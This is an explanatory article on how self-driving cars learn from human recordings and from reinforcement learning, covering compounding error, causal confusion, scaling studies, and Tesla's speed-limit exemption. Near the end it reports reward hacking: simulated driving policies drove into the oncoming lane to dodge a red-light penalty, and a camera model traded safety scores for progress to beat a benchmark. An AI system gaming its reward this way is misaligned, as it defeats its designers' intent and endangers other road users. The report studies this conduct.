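Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to make errors grow more slowly. Developers first train a driving policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then drives, and an expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches. The developers add these answers to the original data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat the process.

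The researchers tried it in a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. Ordinary cloning did not improve as the human expert recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each with one lap of about 1,000 examples, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance and gave no examples of what to do right beside one.

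On public roads, DAgger would require an unfinished policy to make mistakes before an expert could correct it. It also takes a lot of the expert's time, so one variant requests help only in states that it predicts to be risky.

Developers can also create the missing examples. NVIDIA's data-collection cars had cameras to the left and right of the central one. Images from these side cameras showed the road as if the car had drifted sideways, and the engineers paired each image with a steering command that would bring the car back to the right position within two seconds. They simulated further shifts and rotations by warping the images, which also distorted cars, poles and buildings.

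At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that plain cloning could not handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples and separate perception software to process the sensor data. They added synthetic disturbances to the recorded driving, and extra loss terms that penalised undesirable events, such as collisions, and rewarded progress. The resulting model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. Because the extra loss terms reflected what the engineers wanted rather than what the recorded drivers did, this success does not show that imitation alone was enough.

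### What newer theory changes

The εT² bound long suggested that cloning was fundamentally worse than methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this is not always so. Instead of counting wrong steps, they consider the probability ρ that the policy and the expert would disagree at least once during a whole drive. A drive of T steps can't contain more than T bad ones, so:

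extra cost ≤ T × ρ

They showed that, with cross-entropy loss, the upper limit on ρ falls in proportion to the number of recorded drives and does not rise with their length. If ρ is 1%, the limit is six bad steps in a one-minute drive and 60 in a ten-minute one. The limit grows tenfold, as it does with DAgger, but no expert has to correct the car. The researchers also proved that, under the same conditions, no method of consulting the expert can guarantee a better rate for every kind of policy.

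The conditions are demanding. The model must be able to reproduce the expert exactly, and it must use the same parameters throughout the drive, as nearly all practical systems do. The expert must also choose the same action whenever the same state occurs, which human drivers don't do. When the expert's choices vary, the number of recorded drives needed can still grow with the square of the length of a drive. Foster and colleagues accept that consulting an expert often helps in practice, for reasons their assumptions leave out.

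Steering raises a further difficulty because it is continuous. A model can choose the same item from a list as a human did, but it will almost never match a human's steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some systems these tiny differences grow exponentially with the number of steps. At ten steps a second, an error that grew by 5% per step would go from 1 cm to 1.3 metres in ten seconds.

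Their result covers any smooth policy that gives one fixed action per state and learns only from an expert's recordings, even in systems that would settle by themselves after a disturbance. It holds because recordings of good control don't show how the system responds when it is off course. Two systems can look identical in the data but need opposite corrections, so a policy that steadies one may destabilise the other. In the researchers' test system, applying no control eventually worked better than every learned policy.

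The theorem concerns systems designed to be difficult, so it doesn't predict how far a particular car will drift. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways around it. A policy can carry out several planned actions before looking again, or use a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it into an action. Plain cloning can also work if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these remedies, carrying out several actions at a time and spreading out the recordings. The benefit of spread-out data also helps explain why NVIDIA's shifted images and ChauffeurNet's disturbances were useful.

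### Braking because the brake light is on

A cloned policy can also rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a car trained on images that include its dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking, so the model can predict braking accurately from the light alone. On the road, however, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a car that relies on it never starts braking for a pedestrian. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the model has to learn from the pedestrian instead, and it drives better.

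An open-loop test would not reveal this fault, because the light in the recording comes on when the human brakes, whatever the model does.

The car's own past movements can mislead a model in the same way, since a driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is probably still braking. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two models, identical except that one also received the car's recent path. That model was better at predicting held-out human driving. But when it drove, it needed more than twice as many interventions as the other model and had almost twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied too widely to be confident in that difference.

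*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Codevilla and colleagues, documented a related fault in more realistic simulated traffic and named it the inertia problem. A car that is stationary in one frame of a recording, such as at a red light, is nearly always stationary in the next. A model that receives the car's speed as an input can therefore learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and fail to move when the light turns green. The researchers attributed this to a subtle bias in the data. They also found that training the same model on the same data more than once could produce different policies.

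Some remedies hide the misleading input. Bansal and colleagues randomly withheld the car's past motion while training ChauffeurNet. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with many subsets of its inputs. They then found the best subset by running the network with different subsets, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. In their experiments, this method worked better than random withholding and needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger.

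Researchers still disagree about the cause of these failures, and some attribute them to compounding error rather than causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a November paper on robot control, calls such failures a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, whatever name they are given. It notes that each instance has so far needed its own fix, unless developers pay for the general remedy of consulting an expert. It also describes a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the training problem, so more data would not remove the shortcut.

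### Does more data cure these faults?

The largest published test, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of manual driving by the company's safety drivers. The models received five seconds of history and predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. Each prediction was a sequence of small movements from a fixed list.

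The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. As they increased the computing power C used for training, the prediction loss fell along a curve known as a power law, with a constant added:

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, and L∞ is a floor that more computing doesn't lower. The floor may come from people's unpredictability or from the limited data and simplified inputs, but the study could not determine which. To use ten times the computing power efficiently, developers would need a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples.

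Larger models trained on more data also performed better in 30-second closed-loop simulations. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a simulation as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human had, so a car that sensibly waited longer than the human could fail. The result shows that these models copy people better over 30 seconds, which is good evidence against runaway compounding error on that timescale. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

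Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), from the carmaker Li Auto and Chinese research institutions, reported less encouraging results in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained models on 10,000 to 4 million examples, with about 30,000 hours in the largest set. In open-loop tests, the distance between the predicted and human paths fell in proportion to X^−0.188, where X is the number of examples. Doubling the data therefore cut this error by 12%, and halving the error would take about 40 times as much data. Starting from 30,000 hours, that would be 1.2 million hours, more than twice Waymo's collection.

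The closed-loop scores did not follow the same law. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Compliance with traffic rules rose unevenly, which the researchers attributed partly to causal confusion. They caution that the open-loop and closed-loop tests used different settings and that the closed-loop test had only 100 scenarios, so some of the divergence may come from the tests themselves.

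The cloned model in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), by Jeon, Kim and colleagues, stopped improving much earlier, after about 20,000 scenes from Waymo's public dataset. A model they trained by reinforcement learning collided far less often. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so 20,000 of them contain only 50 hours of driving, less than NVIDIA collected in 2016. The researchers had also excluded scenes with traffic lights and overpasses because their simulator could not handle them. The plateau occurred in one model trained on one filtered dataset, and Waymo's results make it unlikely that cloning in general stops improving so soon.

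To examine what their models had learned, Jeon and colleagues also tested whether they could read the future positions of nearby vehicles from the models' internal signals. With more data, the models became better at disregarding distant vehicles, but in near-collisions the signals often reflected the dangerous vehicle too late. The models also drove worse when other vehicles were removed from a scene, which should have made driving easier. This suggests that the models were partly relying on surrounding traffic as a misleading cue, as in the brake-light example.

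Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Waymo enlarged its models along with the data, while Zheng and colleagues kept the same design and varied only the number of examples. Zheng's models also learned by regression towards an average path, which works poorly when drivers act differently in the same situation. Waymo's models instead assigned probabilities to a list of movements.

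The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Zheng and colleagues kept the total at 2 million examples but raised the number showing a rare type of motorway merge, on which their model did badly, from 643 to 2,569. The open-loop error on those merges fell by 23%. By their power law, cutting the average error that much by adding ordinary driving would take about 6 million more examples. Targeted collection is far more efficient, but it works only for situations that developers know about and that drivers have come through often enough to provide examples. Rahmani and colleagues point out that expert data are typically missing for the rare cases that matter most in safety testing.

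## Does copying people limit a car to human performance?

More data can make a copy of human driving more accurate, but an exact copy would also reproduce human crashes. Developers can remove some kinds of mistakes from the copy, mainly those that drivers make at random. Mistakes that most drivers share are much harder to remove.

### The ceiling argument

Let h_t be everything a driver has observed up to step t, a_t the driver's action, and o_(t+1) what the driver observes next. The probability of a whole drive is a product over all its steps:

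P(drive) = Π π(a_t | h_t) × P(o_(t+1) | h_t, a_t)

The first factor is the driver's policy, and the second describes how the car, the road and other people respond. If a copy has exactly the same policy as the recorded drivers and drives the same car on the same roads, every possible drive is as likely as it was for them, including the ones that end in a crash. If the recorded drivers average four crashed vehicles per million miles, the copy will too.

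The limit is also lower than the best driver's performance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved this for a model that learns from k experts who contribute equally in every situation. Writing R for the average quality of someone's decisions, they showed that:

R(copy) = (1/k) × Σ R(expert i) ≤ R(best expert)

If a car's crash rate is the average of the rates of the drivers it copies, the car can't be safer than the safest of them. For example, if five drivers had two, three, four, five and six crashed vehicles per million miles, the car would have four, twice the rate of the safest driver.

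A car trained to copy human drivers can perform worse than they do because its errors compound. To do better than the human benchmark, it has to avoid the mistakes of the drivers it copies, or learn from better drivers than those in the benchmark.

### Dropping random mistakes

A model that assigns probabilities to possible actions doesn't have to choose among them as randomly as people do. Developers can adjust this with a setting called temperature, written τ. In its usual form, it changes each probability p_i to:

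p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ)

Suppose 80% of recorded drivers brake in some situation and 20% wrongly carry on. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model that copies these drivers also carries on 20% of the time. At 0.5 it carries on 6% of the time, and at 0.2 only 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in chess. They trained models to predict the next move in Lichess games between players rated below a chosen limit. The models never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. The researchers call it transcendence when a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data.

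Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Driving may be similar, since most moments are easy and a few decisions determine whether there is a crash.

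A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 1,000-rated players resemble 1,500-rated players who make random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1,500-rated players compared with 2,000-rated ones. They also say their result is evidence that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions no human expert could devise.

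### Five drivers and one decision

Choosing the most probable action works like a majority vote among the recorded drivers. Suppose five drivers each make the wrong choice in 20% of situations. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong at once is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%, but the benefit depends on the drivers making different mistakes.

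| How the drivers err | Each driver's error rate | Majority's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 5.8% |
| All together in 10% of situations, independently in the rest | 20% | 11% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |
| Independently, but more often wrong than right | 60% | 68% |

Adding more drivers would bring the first figure close to zero, but the second would never fall below 10%. In the last case, voting makes the result worse. If 60% of drivers speed on a road, a copy that always chooses the most common action will speed there every time.

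A vote can remove mistakes caused by distraction. When a driver looks at a phone and fails to brake, the recording shows the car continuing despite a reason to brake. Most drivers brake in that situation, so the lapse is in the minority. But a model that also receives the car's recent motion may learn that a car that hasn't braked yet usually keeps going. It could then reproduce the whole lapse, much as the models with the inertia problem stayed still at green lights.

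### Combining drivers' strengths

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the removal of random mistakes "skill denoising" and describe two other ways for a copy to outperform its teachers. They tested skill denoising with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert was right about 20% of the facts, but a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design, but Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people who lack expertise often share the same misconceptions.

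In "skill selection", experts supply most of the data on the subjects they know best. Suppose driver A makes the wrong choice 1% of the time in snow and 5% of the time in dense city traffic, and driver B does the reverse. Over an equal mix of the two conditions, each errs 3% of the time. If A supplies 90% of the snow recordings and B supplies 90% of the city ones, an exact copy errs only 1.4% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. Its advantage over the average of the two drivers is half the average of:

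(A's quality − B's quality) × (A's share of the data − B's share)

Abreu and colleagues prove that this average must be positive for the copy to outperform both. The copy exceeds each individual driver's ability, but the ceiling argument still holds for the recordings as a whole, because they also contain errors 1.4% of the time.

The last route, "skill generalization", means combining knowledge from several experts that no single one has in full. A driving model might learn about snow from some drivers and roadworks from others, then handle snow-covered roadworks, which none of them had encountered. The experiments used written facts, so they show that a model can combine knowledge this way in principle, but not that a car would do so reliably.

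### Copying only good driving

Developers can also choose to imitate safer drivers. Tesla describes its network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans". In Europe, its trained drivers have recorded nearly two million miles of what the company calls "Golden Manual" data for this purpose. Suppose the safer half of drivers have two crashed vehicles per million miles and the other half have six, for an average of four. An exact copy of the safer half would have two, which is half the average.

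The safest drivers are hard to identify from their crashes because crashes are rare. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at the average rate in this example would crash about once in 21 years, and a driver twice as safe about once in 42. A company therefore has to judge recordings by other signs, such as smooth braking, safe following distances and compliance with traffic law. If it chooses the wrong signs, it may select drivers who are comfortable to ride with rather than safe.

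The trained car also doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone, so at three in the morning it drives as the people it copied drove when they were alert. This is an advantage over the drivers in the human benchmark. But the chess results suggest that the gains from selecting good drivers and from using a low temperature partly overlap, since good drivers make fewer random mistakes for the model to drop.

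### How many crashes would better sensing prevent?

IIHS researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby estimated how many crashes would remain if cars saw better than people and were never incapacitated, but otherwise made human decisions (*What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, 2020). They used a federal survey of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow and someone had called emergency medical services. The survey covered 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007, according to *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022).

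| Driver error | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other type of error | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
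| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed | 17% |

The researchers assumed that automated cars would prevent every crash in the first two rows, or 33% of the total. The last three rows describe the other 67%, which could remain. These rows add up to more than 67% because many crashes involved several errors.

One case in the survey shows how errors combine. A driver was going downhill around a wet bend at close to the 40 mph limit when the car slid on standing water, crossed the road and hit a utility pole. Its rear tyres had no tread left, and investigators also judged that the driver was going too fast for the conditions. A self-driving car that detected the water perfectly but drove at the same speed could still have crashed.

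The estimate generously assumes that every vehicle on the road is self-driving, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains. But the survey left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and drowsy driving are more common, so it probably understates the benefit of a driver who can't be incapacitated. The data are also from before most drivers had smartphones.

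PAVE (2020), an education group whose members include developers of automated vehicles, objected that companies can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. It added the shares for speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%) to an initial estimate of 34% and concluded that the cars would prevent 72% of crashes. That total is too high, because some crashes probably involved both speeding and an illegal manoeuvre, and removing one violation doesn't always prevent the crash. But PAVE is right that automated cars in general aren't limited to preventing a third of crashes, since Waymo has already reduced injury crashes by 82%.

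PAVE and IIHS agree more than their dispute suggests. IIHS concluded that self-driving cars would prevent most crashes only if designers put safety before speed and convenience, and PAVE replied that designers would do so. A car that only copies people will put safety first only if the drivers it copied did.

Copying human drivers may not even achieve the 23% that IIHS attributes to better sensing. Suppose a car's sensors detect a pedestrian on a dark road during data collection, but the person driving doesn't see the pedestrian and keeps going. If most drivers miss pedestrians in those conditions, a model trained on the recordings will learn to keep going even when its sensors detect someone. Similarly, if every recorded driver takes a second to respond to a hazard, the model has no examples of a faster response.

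### Red lights and rolling stops in the recordings

Even filtered recordings contain bad driving. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows two examples from the NAVSIM benchmark. A human driver in Singapore travels the wrong way in the opposite lane, and another in Las Vegas turns left against a traffic light.

Lian and colleagues tested their system, PaIR-Drive, on the scenes in which human drivers scored below 80 out of 100 on NAVSIM's revised measure. The system combines a network that copies people with one that uses reinforcement learning to find better variations, such as moving left or slowing down. The human drivers complied with traffic lights in 70.4% of these scenes and scored 50.0 on average. Starting from their recorded paths, PaIR-Drive raised traffic-light compliance to 77.5% and the average score to 60.8, but both measures of comfort got worse.

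On the road, a car would have no recorded human path to improve. When PaIR-Drive started from the output of a leading imitation system instead, it raised that system's score on the original NAVSIM measure from 88.1 to 91.2. When it chose the best of six plans, the score reached 94.0, just below the human drivers' score. The experiment shows that a system can correct some human faults in simulation, but not that it drives more safely than people.

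A model that copies human drivers by choosing their most common action should stop at red lights, because most drivers do. Rolling through stop signs is more worrying because so many people do it. In Tesla's tests on fixed European routes, the safety driver had to intervene at 7.1% of stop signs, compared with 0.3% of pedestrian crossings. Tesla doesn't give the reasons for the interventions, so the difference could come from copied rolling stops or from trouble recognising the signs.

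### Speeding to match traffic

Speeding is the clearest example of a fault that most drivers share. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, doesn't allow systems to speed, so Tesla asked European regulators for an exemption to let its FSD system adjust its speed to the surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

Tesla presents the function as a way to correct misread speed limits. If the software reads a 100 km/h limit as 50 km/h, a car that obeyed the lower limit would be dangerously slow. To support this, Tesla randomly sampled 708 cases in which FSD in its European test cars was exceeding the detected limit with other traffic nearby. Removing low-speed cases left 680. FSD was travelling at or below the median speed of the surrounding vehicles in 668 of those, and it never went faster than the fastest vehicle.

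These figures show that FSD kept pace with traffic, but not whether the traffic was obeying the law. Tesla doesn't report how often the detected limit was wrong. If the limit really was 50 km/h and everyone was driving at 60, a Tesla at 60 would count as a success. Every sample included another vehicle, so the study doesn't show how fast the car drives on an empty road.

The Dutch regulator, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, the approval also included a setting that let drivers raise the car's maximum speed to as much as 50% above the detected limit. Tesla argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers were speeding. Traficom acknowledged that some flexibility is needed when the system misreads a limit, but pointed out that the setting also allows deliberate speeding.

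According to EVwire, Sweden's transport administration objected that systematic speeding "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation, though Sweden later moved towards supporting approval. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, asked the EU to reject both speed functions.

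In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). With a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 24 metres from 55 km/h (10% faster) and 41 metres from 75 km/h (50% faster). EU countries may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

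The developer in this case chose to follow a human habit, so the case isn't direct evidence that imitation made the car speed. But it does show why such habits are hard to remove. In *ADAS L2 developments*, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) of RDW write that end-to-end systems sometimes "cannot practically be bound by specific limits". Developers can still cap a single number such as speed, but a rule such as "slow down when children might be hidden" is much harder to add to a learned model.

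### Too few emergencies to copy

A majority vote needs several drivers who faced similar situations, but emergencies are rare. At an average speed of 25 mph, the 447,000 hours of driving in Waymo's scaling study would cover about 11 million miles. That would include about 37 vehicles in police-reported crashes at the national human rate, and only two serious-injury crashes at Waymo's human benchmark. Waymo's trained drivers probably had fewer of both.

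Crashes are also poor examples to copy, because whatever the driver did failed to prevent them. The most useful recordings are of people who narrowly avoided a crash. Near misses are more common than crashes, but the recordings still cover only a fraction of the ways a vehicle, a cyclist and a child could end up on a collision course.

A car that imitates drivers across a large fleet could learn from far more emergencies than any one person experiences. In the first ten months of 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features covered about 25 billion miles in North America and had more than 38,000 minor collisions. Tesla says its training data include critical situations that most drivers would never encounter, but it doesn't publish how many recordings of such situations it uses or how well the drivers responded.

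The training data also doesn't need to contain an exact match for every situation. In Zhang and colleagues' chess data, most positions after about the fifteenth move were unique, so their models must have learned from similar positions. But their theory assumes that a model is used in the same conditions it was trained in. An unfamiliar emergency breaks that assumption, and emergencies are when a good response matters most.

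### Which human errors remain

Copying is best at removing errors caused by drink, fatigue, distraction and occasional lapses of judgement. A car could therefore be considerably safer than the average driver if the drivers it learns from are also chosen carefully. It might even be safer than each driver it learns from, if their remaining mistakes differ or their strengths complement one another.

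The errors most likely to remain are habitual speeding, following too closely, slow reactions and poor responses to rare emergencies. Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't help when most drivers make the same mistake, and more recordings of the same behaviour only make the copy more faithful to it. To remove these errors, developers have to add something the recordings don't contain, such as a speed cap or a penalty for collisions.

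## Can a car learn by trial and error to drive better than its human examples?

To remove a mistake that most drivers share, developers have to specify which outcomes are bad instead of only training the car on what people did. Reinforcement learning does this with a numerical reward. Some policies trained this way have outscored recorded human drivers in simulation, in the clearest case by covering more distance. No crash data from public roads appear to show how much the method improves safety.

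### State, action and reward

At each step, the policy receives the current state and chooses an action, such as braking. The simulator then moves every road user, returns the next state and gives a reward r. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward from each point onward:

G = r_1 + γ × r_2 + γ² × r_3 + …

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the car makes five decisions a second, a collision ten seconds away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one.

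Most systems also train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected total reward from each state. Suppose a half-trained policy brakes for a pedestrian 60% of the time and carries on 40% of the time. Braking leads to an average total reward of 1.2 and carrying on to −0.5, so the critic's estimate should be about 0.52. Training then makes braking more likely because its average is above that estimate, and carrying on less likely because its average is below it.

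A car that learns by trial and error can learn to brake in a situation where no recorded driver braked, or to brake earlier than any of them did. Its training also includes the results of its own mistakes, so it can learn to recover from the unfamiliar positions that make errors build up in a system trained only to copy human drivers.

### The cost of camera images

A car that starts by driving at random has to practise for a very long time in simulation. The fastest simulators represent the scene as a list of positions, speeds and lane lines instead of drawing it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds of 300,000 to 20 million steps a second on a single consumer graphics processor (GPU). At ten steps per simulated second, even the lower speed gives more than eight hours of driving for every second of computing.

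Realistic camera images are far slower to produce. In *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026), simulating 640 seconds of driving took 524 seconds on eight data-centre GPUs. A large model also has to process every image, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls direct reinforcement learning at that scale "prohibitively sample-inefficient". Researchers therefore often train a teacher policy in a simple simulator, where it receives exact positions, then train a camera-based student to copy it.

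### Adding a reward to imitation

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning that used simple rewards. They then grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was.

Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures. This is good evidence that adding a reward can correct some weaknesses of imitation. But the combined method was compared only with imitation alone, so the result doesn't show that either policy drove better than people.

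### Gigaflow and self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the other vehicles. As the policy improves, the other drivers improve too, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). A single policy learned to control vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on artificial maps without human demonstrations, although *SHRED* (2026) points out that all of them moved according to the same model of a steered vehicle.

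*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites Gigaflow's main result as more than 3 million simulated km between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. For human drivers, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 800,000 km per police-reported crash in the US and 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure equals Cruise's rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles for human ride-hail drivers.

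Gigaflow's distance is almost four times the first human figure and about 120 times the second, but it isn't a comparable safety record because its cars met only copies of themselves, which had all learned the same habits.

Gigaflow also did well among other kinds of traffic. In a test that started from Waymo recordings and used rule-based vehicles as the surrounding traffic, it collided in 0.43% of scenarios, compared with 0.61% for the recorded human paths. That comparison is biased towards Gigaflow, because the recorded paths can't react to the rule-based vehicles.

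### How DriveZero trains its teacher

Xiaomi's *DriveZero*, from September 2026, describes both a teacher and a camera-only student in detail. The teacher starts with random settings and never has to match a human path. Each practice run begins from one of 922,703 scenes in the nuPlan recordings. The teacher receives the positions and recent movements of nearby road users, a map, the state of the traffic lights and one or two goal points. Human driving still somewhat influences the teacher, because the goals are places the recorded driver later reached.

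In half of the simulated worlds, the other vehicles replay the recording, and in the rest they follow simple rules. Sometimes the simulator makes a vehicle ahead brake hard to a stop, which rarely happens in the recordings. The developers ran 196,608 worlds at once on 96 GPUs for about 21 hours. This produced roughly 330 years of simulated driving over 2,400 rounds of training, with 110 steps of 0.2 seconds per run.

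The reward at each step is:

r_t = h_t + (1 − d_t) × (g_t + (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_6) / 110)

- h_t is the penalty for a serious event: −1 for a collision, or a base of −2, adjusted for speed, for leaving the road.
- d_t is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise.
- g_t is 0.5 when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal and 0 otherwise.
- q_1 to q_6 are scores from 0 to 1 for keeping out of other lanes, following the lane's centre, avoiding the kerb, comfort, time to collision and not speeding.

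Before discounting, a flawless run that reaches the goal earns 1.5. A car that drives perfectly for half the run and then collides before reaching its goal ends with about −0.5. Because the six scores are multiplied together, a car that gets 0.9 on each earns 53% of the available reward for that step, and a car that gets zero on any of them earns none of it.

These numbers also reflect judgements about safety. The penalty for leaving the road is about twice the penalty for a collision, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same as for scraping a parked car.

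The formula doesn't include red lights. In a separate experiment, the developers added a reward for obeying them, and the violation rate fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. But all six nuPlan scores fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan doesn't penalise running a red light. The teacher behind the published scores trained without that reward.

It scored higher than the replayed human paths on every nuPlan test. On one common set of scenarios in which the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, it scored 95.2, compared with 93.5 for the human paths.

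### How the student learns from the teacher

The student's only inputs are images from four cameras, the car's own motion and a navigation command. For each recorded scene, the teacher drove for four seconds from the recorded position, and the student learned to predict the teacher's path from the camera images. The student itself never trained in a simulator.

The student proposes 64 paths. Training moves only the closest one towards the teacher's path, so different proposals can specialise in different manoeuvres. Another part of the network learns to predict how NAVSIM would score each path, and the student chooses the path with the highest predicted score.

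The developers compared different examples for the student to copy, using a smaller version of the model. It scored 93.9 on NAVSIM when it copied human paths and 93.6 when it copied the teacher's, so the teacher's driving was no better to copy by this measure. The score rose to 94.4 only when the teacher also showed how to reach other goals from the same starting positions, such as by making a turn that the recorded driver had not made.

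### What a score of 95.3 says about crashes

The final student also trained on 237,000 simulated scenes. The table breaks down the NAVSIM score with which it beat the recorded human drivers.

| NAVSIM component | Recorded humans | *DriveZero* student |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
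| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall score | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The student did worse than the human drivers on all three safety components but made up the lost points by driving further. Hitting a static object loses half as many points as hitting a road user, so the student's average collision score of 99.2 means it caused a collision in 0.8% to 1.6% of the four-second scenes. The true gap in collisions may be smaller, because NAVSIM leaves out scenes in which the human scored badly. But these figures are not evidence that the student would crash less often than a person.

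The developers show several scenes in which the human hesitated or stayed stopped although the road ahead looked clear, while the student drove on. That is an improvement if the road really was clear. Because the student also chose its paths by predicting how NAVSIM's formula would score them, some of its lead may disappear in tests that score driving differently.

Xiaomi has also run the system on public roads, in what the developers call a small fleet. These cars used a version of the teacher, not the camera-only student that beat the human score. The developers retrained it with self-play on Xiaomi's own recordings, and separate software supplied the positions of surrounding vehicles and lanes. They demonstrated it on a crowded city street and published a video, but gave no mileage, takeover counts or crash figures.

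### Driving around a red light

A policy can earn a reward in a way its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Sisask and colleagues found an example when they tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. They trained two policies, each about a tenth of Gigaflow's size, on a map with 436 km of lanes. In the driving simulator CARLA, their policies scored 17 to 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow had scored 92 to 99.

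The researchers examined 110 cases in which the better of their two designs ran a red light. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but their own simulator did not. In the other 16%, the car drove into the oncoming lane to avoid the penalty. This worked in their simulator because it represented a red light as a line across only the lane entering the junction.

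Penalising cars for driving through the junction on red would close that loophole, but developers can fix only the loopholes they notice. The fault isn't inevitable, though, since Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations in the same tests after being trained with a reward that Sisask and colleagues believe was very similar.

Their cars also relied on other road users to cooperate. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one approaching from a side road with a stop line, which they treated as a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the result changed in only one encounter. The cars were adjusting to each other and apparently ignoring the lines.

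This works when both cars run the same policy. But a person driving on the main road expects the other car to wait, and may not brake if it pulls out. The car also drove across in front of pedestrians in 15% of the tests where someone was already walking over a crosswalk, and the reward included nothing for letting pedestrians cross.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

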